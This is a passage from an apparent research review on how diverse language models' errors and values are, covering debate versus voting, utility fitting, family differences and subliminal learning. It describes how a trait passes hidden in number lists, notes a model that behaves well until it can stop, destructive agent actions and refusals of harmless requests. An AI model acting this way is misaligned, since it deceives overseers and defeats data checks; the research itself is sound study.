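Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models. Each team produced nine answers, either in three rounds of debate or independently, and chose a final answer by majority vote. Debate was about one percentage point less accurate than voting without discussion (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6 points), and the result was nearly the same on a second set of questions. Teams of four different models did about equally well with either method. When the debaters were copies of one model, debate was about as accurate as voting but processed 3.4 times as many tokens.

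In debate, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model, perhaps because wrong majorities in mixed teams are less often unanimous. But nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers, and voting with the same number of answers worked at least as well.

A team's accuracy depended mainly on how strong its members were. Debating teams of three models averaged 93.7% when the models were strong, 87.0% when they were middling, and 75.6% when they were weak. Ferreira and colleagues found no benefit from including more model families after controlling for the members' strength. Some weak and middling teams beat their best member by at least ten points on knowledge questions, and in those cases voting gained 16.4 points and debate 13.5. These were the most successful cases, so they don't show what gains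 are typical.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several debate methods. Teams that mixed different models usually scored between the best and the worst teams made of copies of one model, and only occasionally above the best.

For creative work, debate can reduce the variety that comes from mixing models. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting on two tasks, using five models from different families. Debate raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 on one task and from 78.8 to 84.1 on the other, but it lowered diversity between sessions from 3.41 to 3.29 and from 2.89 to 2.63. Debate may therefore suit someone who wants one good story better than someone who wants twenty different ones.

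### Learning to fail on different cases

The experiments so far combine whatever models are available. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) asks whether a developer with one data set can deliberately train several accurate predictors that rarely all fail on the same case, and finds that the answer depends on why the predictors fail.

Sometimes separately trained predictors all fail because of the data they share. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose good credit doesn't show in the usual way, and a bank trains its predictors on 1,000 applicants. There is a 37% chance that the data contain nobody from that group. If so, every predictor may reject the group's members, and retraining with new seeds won't help. To bring the chance of missing the group below 1%, the bank needs about 4.6 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally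 that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires a multiple of the original data that grows with log(1/γ).

In other cases the seed is at fault, and most other seeds would have given the right answer. New seeds then help, provided the training method is stable in a particular sense. If one fixes the seed and draws two data sets from the same source, the two resulting predictors must disagree about any given case with probability at most ρ. Let q, which must be below one half, be the chance that a single run gets the case wrong. Then on all but a fraction √ρ of data sets, the chance that k runs with new seeds all fail is at most

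(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, for example, three runs all fail with probability at most 0.8% on at least 90% of data sets. Stability across data sets produces diversity between runs because it means that failures come from the seed, so a run with a new seed has a real chance of succeeding where another failed.

This stability requires a lot of data, in an amount that grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster. For a small number of predictors, it takes less data to train each one on its own share. If every share is as large as the original data set, the chance that all k fail is qᵏ. If the total is fixed, each predictor sees less data and becomes less accurate, but splitting can still help when the goal is to avoid joint failure. For two predictors trained on separate halves, the guaranteed rate of joint failure is lower, by a logarithmic factor, than the worst-case error rate of one predictor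 trained on all the data. This assumes that at least one of the predictors the method can learn is perfect.

Cohen and colleagues also consider predictors that share a pretrained base model, as when several firms adapt the same one. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give every model adapted from it a 5% or a 35% chance of error on some case, for an average of 20%. Three firms with separate base models would all fail on that case 0.8% of the time. If they shared one, they would all fail 2.15% of the time, although each firm's own error rate would still be 20%.

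The theory concerns yes-or-no decisions with a fixed truth, so it leaves out an important cause of shared errors in language models. If a false belief is common on the web, every large sample of web text will contain it, so training models on separate samples won't make their errors on that point independent.

### Whether convergence caps diversity

One could argue that convergence limits the diversity gained from separate training runs. On this argument, models' representations become more alike as the models improve, and models with similar representations make similar mistakes. The correlation r between their errors therefore rises. Since a group is equivalent to at most 1/r independent models, extra training runs add less and less.

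The arithmetic at the end of the argument is sound under its assumptions. The weak point is the unmeasured link between similar representations and similar mistakes. The argument could leave out representations and start from the evidence that r rises with accuracy, but it would then be about converging errors, which could have causes other than similar representations.

Agreement on correct answers does not make a group of models less accurate, but a calculation of their independence can still count it as redundancy. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that its five models provide about 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation appears to use the models' votes rather than their errors. If so, five perfect models would count as one independent evaluation.

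Results can also improve while r rises. Suppose one model checks another, and both err on 20% of yes-or-no questions with a correlation of 0.2. When the first model errs, the checker errs too with probability 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8, or 36%, so 7.2% of all answers contain an undetected error. Now suppose their successors err on only 5% of questions, with a correlation of 0.5. With more correlated errors, the new checker misses 53% of the first model's errors. But undetected errors fall to 2.6% of all answers, because the first model errs less often.

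Models with the same concepts can also differ in their knowledge and their approach to a problem. Two doctors may understand anatomy in the same way, but only one may have seen a case of leprosy, and they may order tests in a different sequence. The experiments with repeated answers support this, since a vote among nine answers from one of Ferreira and colleagues' models is better than a single answer, even though all nine come from the same weights. If one network can provide useful variety, similarity between two networks can't rule it out. Models may also differ in their preferences, which error correlations don't measure.

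How much convergence limits what extra models add depends on the task. If a program can check each answer, as it can for many mathematical proofs, one correct attempt is enough, and the problems that no model can solve set the limit. The effect of convergence is clearest when nobody can check the answers and the models have to vote, where the limit depends on the questions that most models get wrong. For numerical estimates, the limit is close to 1/r.

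### Lowering the correlation, and what it costs

The correlation r depends on the group of models and the task, and developers can try to lower it. The easy methods don't seem to work. Kohli asked the same nine judges the same questions in several ways.

| Change | Average error correlation | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.391 | 72.0% |
| Different wording | 0.394 | 72.5% |
| Reversed order of the possible answers | 0.399 | 72.9% |
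| More randomness in the output | 0.393 | 71.8% |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | 0.456 | 69.2% |

Reasoning made the judges' errors more similar. Keeping only the best judge from each family also reduced the effective number of judges, from 2.2 to 1.9. Having seven judges instead of nine explains only part of this drop, which implies that the correlation between judges' errors also rose, to about 0.44. As in the earlier studies, the most accurate models shared more of their errors.

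Giving models different personas can lower their accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues instructed debating models to act as characters such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Three nearly identical characters lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on three of the tasks. Very different characters did less harm, but still did no better than debaters without personas, and their first answers didn't disagree more. Stronger models lost less accuracy, so the drop may be smaller for frontier models. Varying the randomness from one answer to the next had no detectable effect on accuracy.

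Changing the training data and objective, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did with image models, is still the clearest success. Accuracy barely fell, since the partner networks were about as good as the original, but each partner required its own training run and in some cases an enormous new data set. The result agrees with the theory, because separate data help with failures that new seeds can't fix.

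A large enough fall in r would justify some loss of individual accuracy. Lowering r from 0.5 to 0.2 in a group of five cuts the variance of the average from 0.6s² to 0.36s², so each model's typical error could grow by 29% before the average became less accurate than it was. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. None of these language-model experiments achieved such a fall. They tested published models and different ways of prompting and combining them, but didn't train equally accurate models on substantially different data to see how far r would drop.

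## Whether separately trained models share values

Researchers test what a model values in three ways. They ask for its opinion, for example on how much wealth matters. They offer it many choices between outcomes and look for a consistent pattern. Or they give it a task and observe how it behaves. These methods can give different results, just as a person might praise thrift, pick the cheaper of two holidays in a questionnaire, and then book the expensive one.

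Language models show a similar gap between the values they claim and the values their choices express. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, and asked them to choose what to do in everyday dilemmas. The average correlation between claimed and expressed values was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. The gap seems to widen when models act on their own. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that do well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively in stress tests that involve conflicting goals or social pressure. Two models that express the same opinions may therefore behave quite differently.

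### Fitting utilities to choices

Most of the evidence that models' values converge comes from choices between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two possible states of the world, labelled A and B, and asked for the letter of the one they preferred. They usually asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders. They used the answers to estimate the probability that a model prefers one outcome to the other.

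A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Since a model's answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ again converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the choices.

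Suppose a model picks receiving a kayak over receiving $10 in 69% of trials, and a 10% fall in global poverty over the kayak in 93%. Suppose also that every variance is ½, so the square root equals 1. If the $10 has a utility of 0, the kayak has a utility of 0.5, because Φ(0.5) is 0.69, and the fall in poverty has a utility of 2, because Φ(2 − 0.5) is 0.93. These utilities predict that the model will pick the fall in poverty over the $10 in 98% of trials. If it usually picks the $10 instead, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities fits them.

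Three outcomes leave only one choice to test a fitted utility function, but 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. If a function fitted to some of those choices predicts others, it describes a real regularity in the model's answers. This doesn't show that the model has desires or that it would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

### The evidence for convergence

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier, across 500 outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models had clearer preferences, and their choices fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Simple classifiers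 could also predict the utilities from the models' internal vectors, more accurately in larger models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared models' utilities by taking the cosine similarity between two models' lists of 500 average utilities. This similarity rose substantially with capability, including between models from different families. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much utilities varied within the group. The variation was smaller among more capable models. They call this utility convergence.

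Like CKA, cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest contrasts. Suppose a second model has the utilities from the example above, but with those of the kayak and the $10 swapped. The similarity between the two lists, each centred on zero, is still 0.88, because both models assign the fall in poverty a much higher utility than the other two outcomes. Two models could therefore score highly by agreeing that asteroid impacts are bad and poverty relief is good, and still disagree about most of the choices that people find difficult.

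Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data causes the convergence, and that models' evaluations of the world may converge with scale as their descriptions of it do. This is a hypothesis they didn't test, since they compared models' utilities rather than their internal vectors and didn't vary the training data. The models they list are also all chat models, so developers might have given them similar values in post-training by rewarding much the same polite and harmless behaviour.

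### Wording and forced choices

Small changes in a question can change a model's answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In a second test, models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. The models' ratings shifted when they had to give reasons first, and on some values even when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

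Mazeika and colleagues ran similar checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions in long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. The two results are compatible. Rewording might change many of a model's answers to survey questions on which it has only a slight leaning, but it is unlikely to make the model prefer a kayak to a fall in global poverty. Stability over 500 very different outcomes is therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a view on a close question.

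A forced choice can also create a preference where there was none. The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to the utility of saving N lives there, and then looked for the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reached the same height. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same countries with rating scales. On a scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair.

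Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the test had produced the preferences. That is reasonable for a model asked for its opinion, but "no preference" may also be just the answer it has learned to give to such questions. A recruiter can sincerely tick "no preference" on a form about nationality and still call some applicants back more often. A model that has to rank patients or divide a budget gets no neutral option, so the forced choice may predict its behaviour better. Neither format can establish what the model would do, which the two studies didn't test.

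Mazeika and colleagues partly address the problem of indifference. Some models always pick the first option in a close comparison, whichever outcome it describes. Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then predict the models' choices much better. The researchers conclude that always picking the same letter is how a model expresses indifference. But a weak model that hasn't understood the question might also always answer "A", and averaging would produce the same 50–50 split.

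### Stronger models answer more consistently

If weak models' answers are noisy, their utilities will look dissimilar even if the underlying preferences are the same. Psychologists have a standard formula for this. If r is the true correlation between two models' preferences, the correlation that a test finds is about

r · √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the models' reliabilities, meaning the correlation between two separate tests of the same model. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 for every pair of models. Two weak models with a reliability of 0.4 will show a correlation of 0.36, and two strong ones with a reliability of 0.95 will show 0.86. This would look like convergence, although nothing had changed except the noise.

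Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that noise contributes to the trend, since their weaker models had less coherent preferences. Correcting for this noise would require a reliability estimate for every model, but they checked the effect of wording on only two, both from OpenAI. It is unknown how much convergence would remain after the correction.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a re-test. It tested 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they chose, so the choice had a small consequence. One experiment used ten types of question, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgements, and another used professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy.

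The 20 models ranked the ten types of question similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Nearly all of them preferred "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues had constructed from what models write when they can write anything. Agreement on putting these first would alone have produced a correlation of only about 0.27, so the models must have agreed about other types too. They also favoured explaining concepts, and all 20 avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations.

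Agreement on the professional tasks was weaker, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 and some pairs near or below zero. Weak models tended to resemble other weak models, and strong models other strong ones. Noise alone can't produce this pattern. In the example above, where models differ only in noise, a weak model would correlate more with a strong model (0.55) than with another weak one (0.36). So the weak and strong models probably have different preferences about work. Simple convergence doesn't explain the pattern either, because weak models should then differ from one another as well as from strong ones. The weak models are also mostly older, and models of the same generation may resemble each other because developers trained them in similar ways.

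Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences. But some weak models strongly favoured whichever option came first (or second), which by itself creates circular preferences. Leaving these models out weakened the correlation for questions from −0.67 to −0.60. For professional tasks, the remaining correlation was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, arguing that a model with circular preferences is incoherent whatever the cause. That may be right for judging coherence, but position bias is not a value that two models could share.

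Utility functions still fit the choices of more recent models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to choices that seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found circular preferences that no single ranking can explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. If a model switches between rankings, its fitted utilities are an average of them, so two models with similar utilities could still have quite different rankings.

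### Where model families differ

Huang and colleagues report the strongest agreement of any of these studies. They took their dilemmas from 3,000 Reddit posts by people seeking advice. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions expressing each of the ten values, and the models under test chose among four actions at a time. The correlation between any two models in how often they chose each value was 0.99 or 1.00, even though five of the models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones.

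This correlation compares ten overall percentages, not 15,000 individual answers. Two models could each choose benevolence 20% of the time but never on the same question, and their profiles would still match. The options may also differ in quality. If the action written for benevolence is usually sensible advice and the action written for power usually isn't, any competent adviser will end up with a similar profile.

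Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, examined individual answers and found much more disagreement. They generated requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, so a model has to weigh following instructions against the interests of the business. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value.

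At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of more than 300,000 requests. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a disagreement in at least one pair is easy to find. But more than 70,000 requests, nearly a quarter, produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. For example, three Claude models declined to write a letter in the voice of a grieving user's late father, while other models treated the request as harmless.

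Many of the differences were between developers. On the requests where the models' responses differed most, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking. Models from the same developer also differed on other values, such as business effectiveness, which one model expressed 4.5 times as often as another.

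Zhang and colleagues chose requests on which models were likely to differ, so their results don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Claude 4 Opus identified the values expressed in each answer, and it may describe its own family of models differently from competitors. Some of the differences also had causes other than the models' values. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions because Anthropic had added a separate filter for biological risks.

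Other comparisons also find differences between families:

| Preference | What the models share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Financial risk | All avoid risk | Estimates vary nearly fourfold across families |
| Causing harm for a greater good | Not reported | GPT-4.1 accepts it less than Gemma 3 or Llama 3.3, and QwQ accepts it more |
| US policy | Most cluster on the political left | Small differences within the cluster |

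The first row comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). Every model in that paper was averse to risk, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. A fourfold difference in risk aversion can matter a good deal. Under a standard economic formula, an investor with a risk aversion of 0.5 would accept a certain $93 in place of an even chance of $50 or $150, while one with a risk aversion of 2 would accept $75. (These values are illustrative, not the paper's estimates.) Two risk-averse models could therefore choose different portfolios for the same client.

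The second row comes from *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which presented each of 32 dilemmas ten times. The developer doesn't determine the result, since QwQ and Qwen2.5, both from Alibaba's Qwen team, differ more than Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 do.

The third row comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utilities to 150 policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump. Most of the real models were close together on the left. This is fairly good evidence that models agree on questions that divide people, but it applies to models from 2024, and later ones may have diverged.

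These results suggest that models agree on the direction of many preferences but differ in their strength, which matters when two values conflict. Nearly every model favours both honesty and kindness, but a user who asks what to tell a friend about their bad novel will notice which one the model puts first.

### Base models and post-training

If similar values came only from pretraining data, a model family's values should already be visible in its base model and survive post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this for differences between families. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model. The reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores in post-training to steer another model toward the answers people prefer.

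Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. One pair of models came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

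Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the two kinds of word. They also trained reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and report that the difference persisted. Pretraining can therefore give two model families different values, and later training on identical human preferences doesn't necessarily remove the difference.

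Among chat models, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with model size in both families, with one exception. This growth is the opposite of convergence, but the result comes from a single question, and the score gives more weight to words that a model is likely to produce. A large model that assigns more probability to its top-ranked word will show a bigger gap even if it ranks the words in the same order as a small one. Christian and colleagues also measured preferences for words, which is quite different from measuring how models choose between policies or decide whether to deceive a user.

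Post-training can change values too, and its first stage may matter most. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked a model's stances on abortion and other contested topics through two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the answers that people rated more highly (preference optimization). Supervised fine-tuning set the model's stances, and preference optimization with two popular data sets barely changed them. Those data sets might contain little about abortion, so a developer might still be able to change a stance at the second stage.

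Even if models acquire similar values from similar text, a developer can change those values with a modest amount of further training. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model and profiles from the US census to simulate a citizens' assembly, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political leaning shrank. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training an open-source model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, which the model also showed on choices it hadn't seen in training.

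None of these experiments shows how much of the agreement between models comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. To find out, one could fit utilities to both the base and chat models of several families and see whether the families were already alike before post-training. Wang and colleagues had no base models to test, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which compares five ways of post-training, doesn't score its base models. One obstacle is that base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions. Christian and colleagues avoided this by comparing word probabilities, which might also work for whole outcomes.

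### Agreement with people

Models might agree with each other simply because they agree with most people. If two models each correlate at 0.9 with average human opinion and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other. Only agreement beyond that would be specific to models.

Much of what the models agree on seems to be common human opinion. Huang and colleagues gave a sample of their dilemmas to people in the United States and used the answers of 47 who had paid attention. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile, as high as the correlation between models. On the questionnaire, the correlation was 0.91. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, also finds that models often match human moral standards and tend to avoid harm and judge actions by their consequences.

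But models resemble the average person more than they resemble individual people, who differ widely. Correlations between individual participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this range is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 with five different wordings. If a person chose a value 10% of the time, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points in either direction. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the range, since some participants' priorities were nearly the reverse of others'. Ten people giving advice would probably disagree more than these ten models did.

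The average person in these comparisons is also Western. All of Huang and colleagues' participants were born and living in the United States, and the review reports that models reproduce Western norms and miss much of the world's moral variety. If a Chinese company's model matches the American average, it doesn't necessarily reflect values that all humans share.

Other shared preferences seem more specific to models. Wang and colleagues let each of their 20 models write 20 essays on any subject, and a model classified 84% of the essays as "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes. Twenty people probably wouldn't produce such a collection. The agreement disappeared when the models had tools and free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The models also avoided questions when an honest answer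 would be unwelcome, and they avoided long tedious tasks more than long creative ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test people, who may well avoid the same things.

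## Whether similar representations carry similar values

If separately trained models learn the same concepts, they might also learn the same values. That would explain the utility convergence that Mazeika and colleagues reported, and they suggest a similar explanation. Researchers could then learn a good deal about one model's values by studying another's internal vectors.

The argument that two models with shared concepts also share values has three steps. In the case of honesty, the first is that both models represent it, grouping honest acts together and apart from deceitful ones. The second is that both represent it as good. The third is that both act on it even when doing so has a downside, for example when a user wants help with a misleading advert.

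Similarity scores provide evidence only about the first step, and that evidence is incomplete. Two language models could place the same words closest to "honesty" but differ in whether they classify a tactful omission as honest.

A language model can represent the fact that most people approve of honesty without favouring honesty itself. It learns this fact from its training text, just as it learns that people in Britain drive on the left, because it needs the fact to predict what people write. To predict a con artist's monologue in a novel, it must also represent how honesty looks to someone who doesn't value it.

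Huang and colleagues found a gap between claimed and expressed values, which suggests that the third step can fail even when a model's answers describe honesty as good.

### Knowing a value and holding it

The best-known form of this objection is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

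The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a model could hold every true belief about honesty and have no motive to be honest. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, because even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent could have a stronger desire that overrides them, or could become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man has the same concepts of pain and of Tuesday as everyone else, and he may plan for other days very well.

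The orthogonality thesis concerns possible agents, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that any particular combination of intelligence and goals is easy to build. It means that shared concepts don't guarantee shared values. Language models could still easily share values, because developers train them on similar text and then reward similar behaviour. How often trained models that share concepts also share values is an empirical question.

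### Training that points to a concept

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a reason to expect that networks with similar representations might also have similar values. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values somewhere, but nobody could locate them and train a system to pursue them. Neural networks seem to store many high-level concepts much more simply. A network may represent trees with a single unit or direction, even though nobody designed it to. Wentworth's explanation is that trees are a natural abstraction, and he thinks human values, though just as messy in detail, could have a similarly simple representation.

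Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values. Suppose a developer then trains such a network on people's feedback, which is only a rough guide to what they want. Raters might, for example, reward some confident answers that are wrong. If the feedback is noisy enough, "what people want" fits it about as well as "what these raters reward", and the network already has the first concept. More precise feedback would let the network learn the raters' habits instead, while very poor feedback wouldn't pick out human values at all. Wentworth estimates a 10–20% chance that training succeeds in this way if the simple representation exists, and about a 10% chance that both steps happen. These are one researcher's guesses from 2020, before the chat models tested in the previous section.

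On this argument, two models from different developers will share values if training picks out the same concept in both. That concept could be "what people want" or "what raters reward", though developers hope for the first. If one developer's feedback favours caution and the other's favours compliance, the models' values will differ, and their shared concepts will only have made those values quicker to learn.

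A concept of human values is also useful to a model that doesn't hold them. Commenters on Wentworth's post worry about a system that pursues some other goal and behaves well until it can safely stop, for which it would need a good idea of what its trainers wanted to see. Wentworth expects deception to be the main way his path fails, but his concern is training that rewards looking right, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

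### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect called subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up another's preference from data that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
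2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those lists. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to the student, 100 times each.

With wolves as the animal and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the original weights without changing them. With a simpler correction, the share reached only 20.8%. The best student's share fell to 12.9% when they left out "You are Qwen", the standard opening text that had preceded every training example. The effect vanished when they retrained all the weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal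 Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did transfer a trait by retraining all the weights of a much smaller model, so "artifact" may be too strong.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Tang and colleagues summarize: under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version needs only a little algebra. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a small multiple of JᵀJd, and the overlap between that move and the teacher's change is proportional to

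d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, d, and it moves partly in that direction whenever their outputs differ. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If d came from a small step of training the teacher on the trait, the student moves toward the trait too.

A student with different starting weights has a different table J. Most of the difference that training reduces is the ordinary difference between two separate models, and the student's weight updates need not overlap with the change that would give it the trait.

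In the experiment, an instruction gave the teacher its trait without changing its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal vectors. The student learned a closely aligned vector, and undoing the student's shift along it removed over half of the trait. The researchers propose that the vector for "loves cats" makes the model talk about cats, an effect that would occur in any model, and also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. A student with the same weights can reproduce the altered numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it fond of cats.

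The vector for "loves cats" should affect numbers differently in a different model. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo, which belong to different model families. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote with the same trait, so learning that vector from Qwen's numbers would not improve OLMo's predictions.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which counts against the idea that values spread between models through shared concepts. Qwen and OLMo presumably have much the same concept of a cat, so if having the concept were enough for transfer, the student's model family should hardly matter. The result is compatible with representational convergence, since two models can represent cats and their resemblance to other animals in the same way but differ in whether activating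 the concept of a cat makes 378 a more likely output than 412.

### Transfer without shared starting weights

Tang and colleagues showed that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. They used small base models, mostly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a student as successful if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student trained on ordinary numbers did.

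| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so the earlier negative results probably came from experiments that were too small or too few to detect a weak effect. But the effect between different models is weak, and the last column overstates it by leaving out the unsuccessful students. Some of it may come from how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, 40–92% of the same-model effect remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Models trained on similar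 text could well share a few loose associations between numbers and words.

Another method gave much stronger transfer between models. The student wrote ordinary text, and at each word the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. A fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built from a different base model passed on more of this fondness than a teacher built from the student's own base model. But the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" even where the text mentions no bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal in a related version of the method, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one. So the training signal largely carried direct information about bears, in a form that a filter on the text would miss.

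With this method, the smallest Pythia model's preference transferred to every larger one tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred in the other direction. CKA and the neighbour score are symmetric, so neither could predict this difference.

Preferences for animals are very different from a view on lying, and it isn't even clear that the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of this kind use teachers that love the animal. A student that mentions owls more often may have picked up a liking for owls or only the concept of owls. A teacher that hates owls could distinguish these cases, because a student that had picked up only the concept would still mention owls more often.

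### Carrying a behaviour from one model to another

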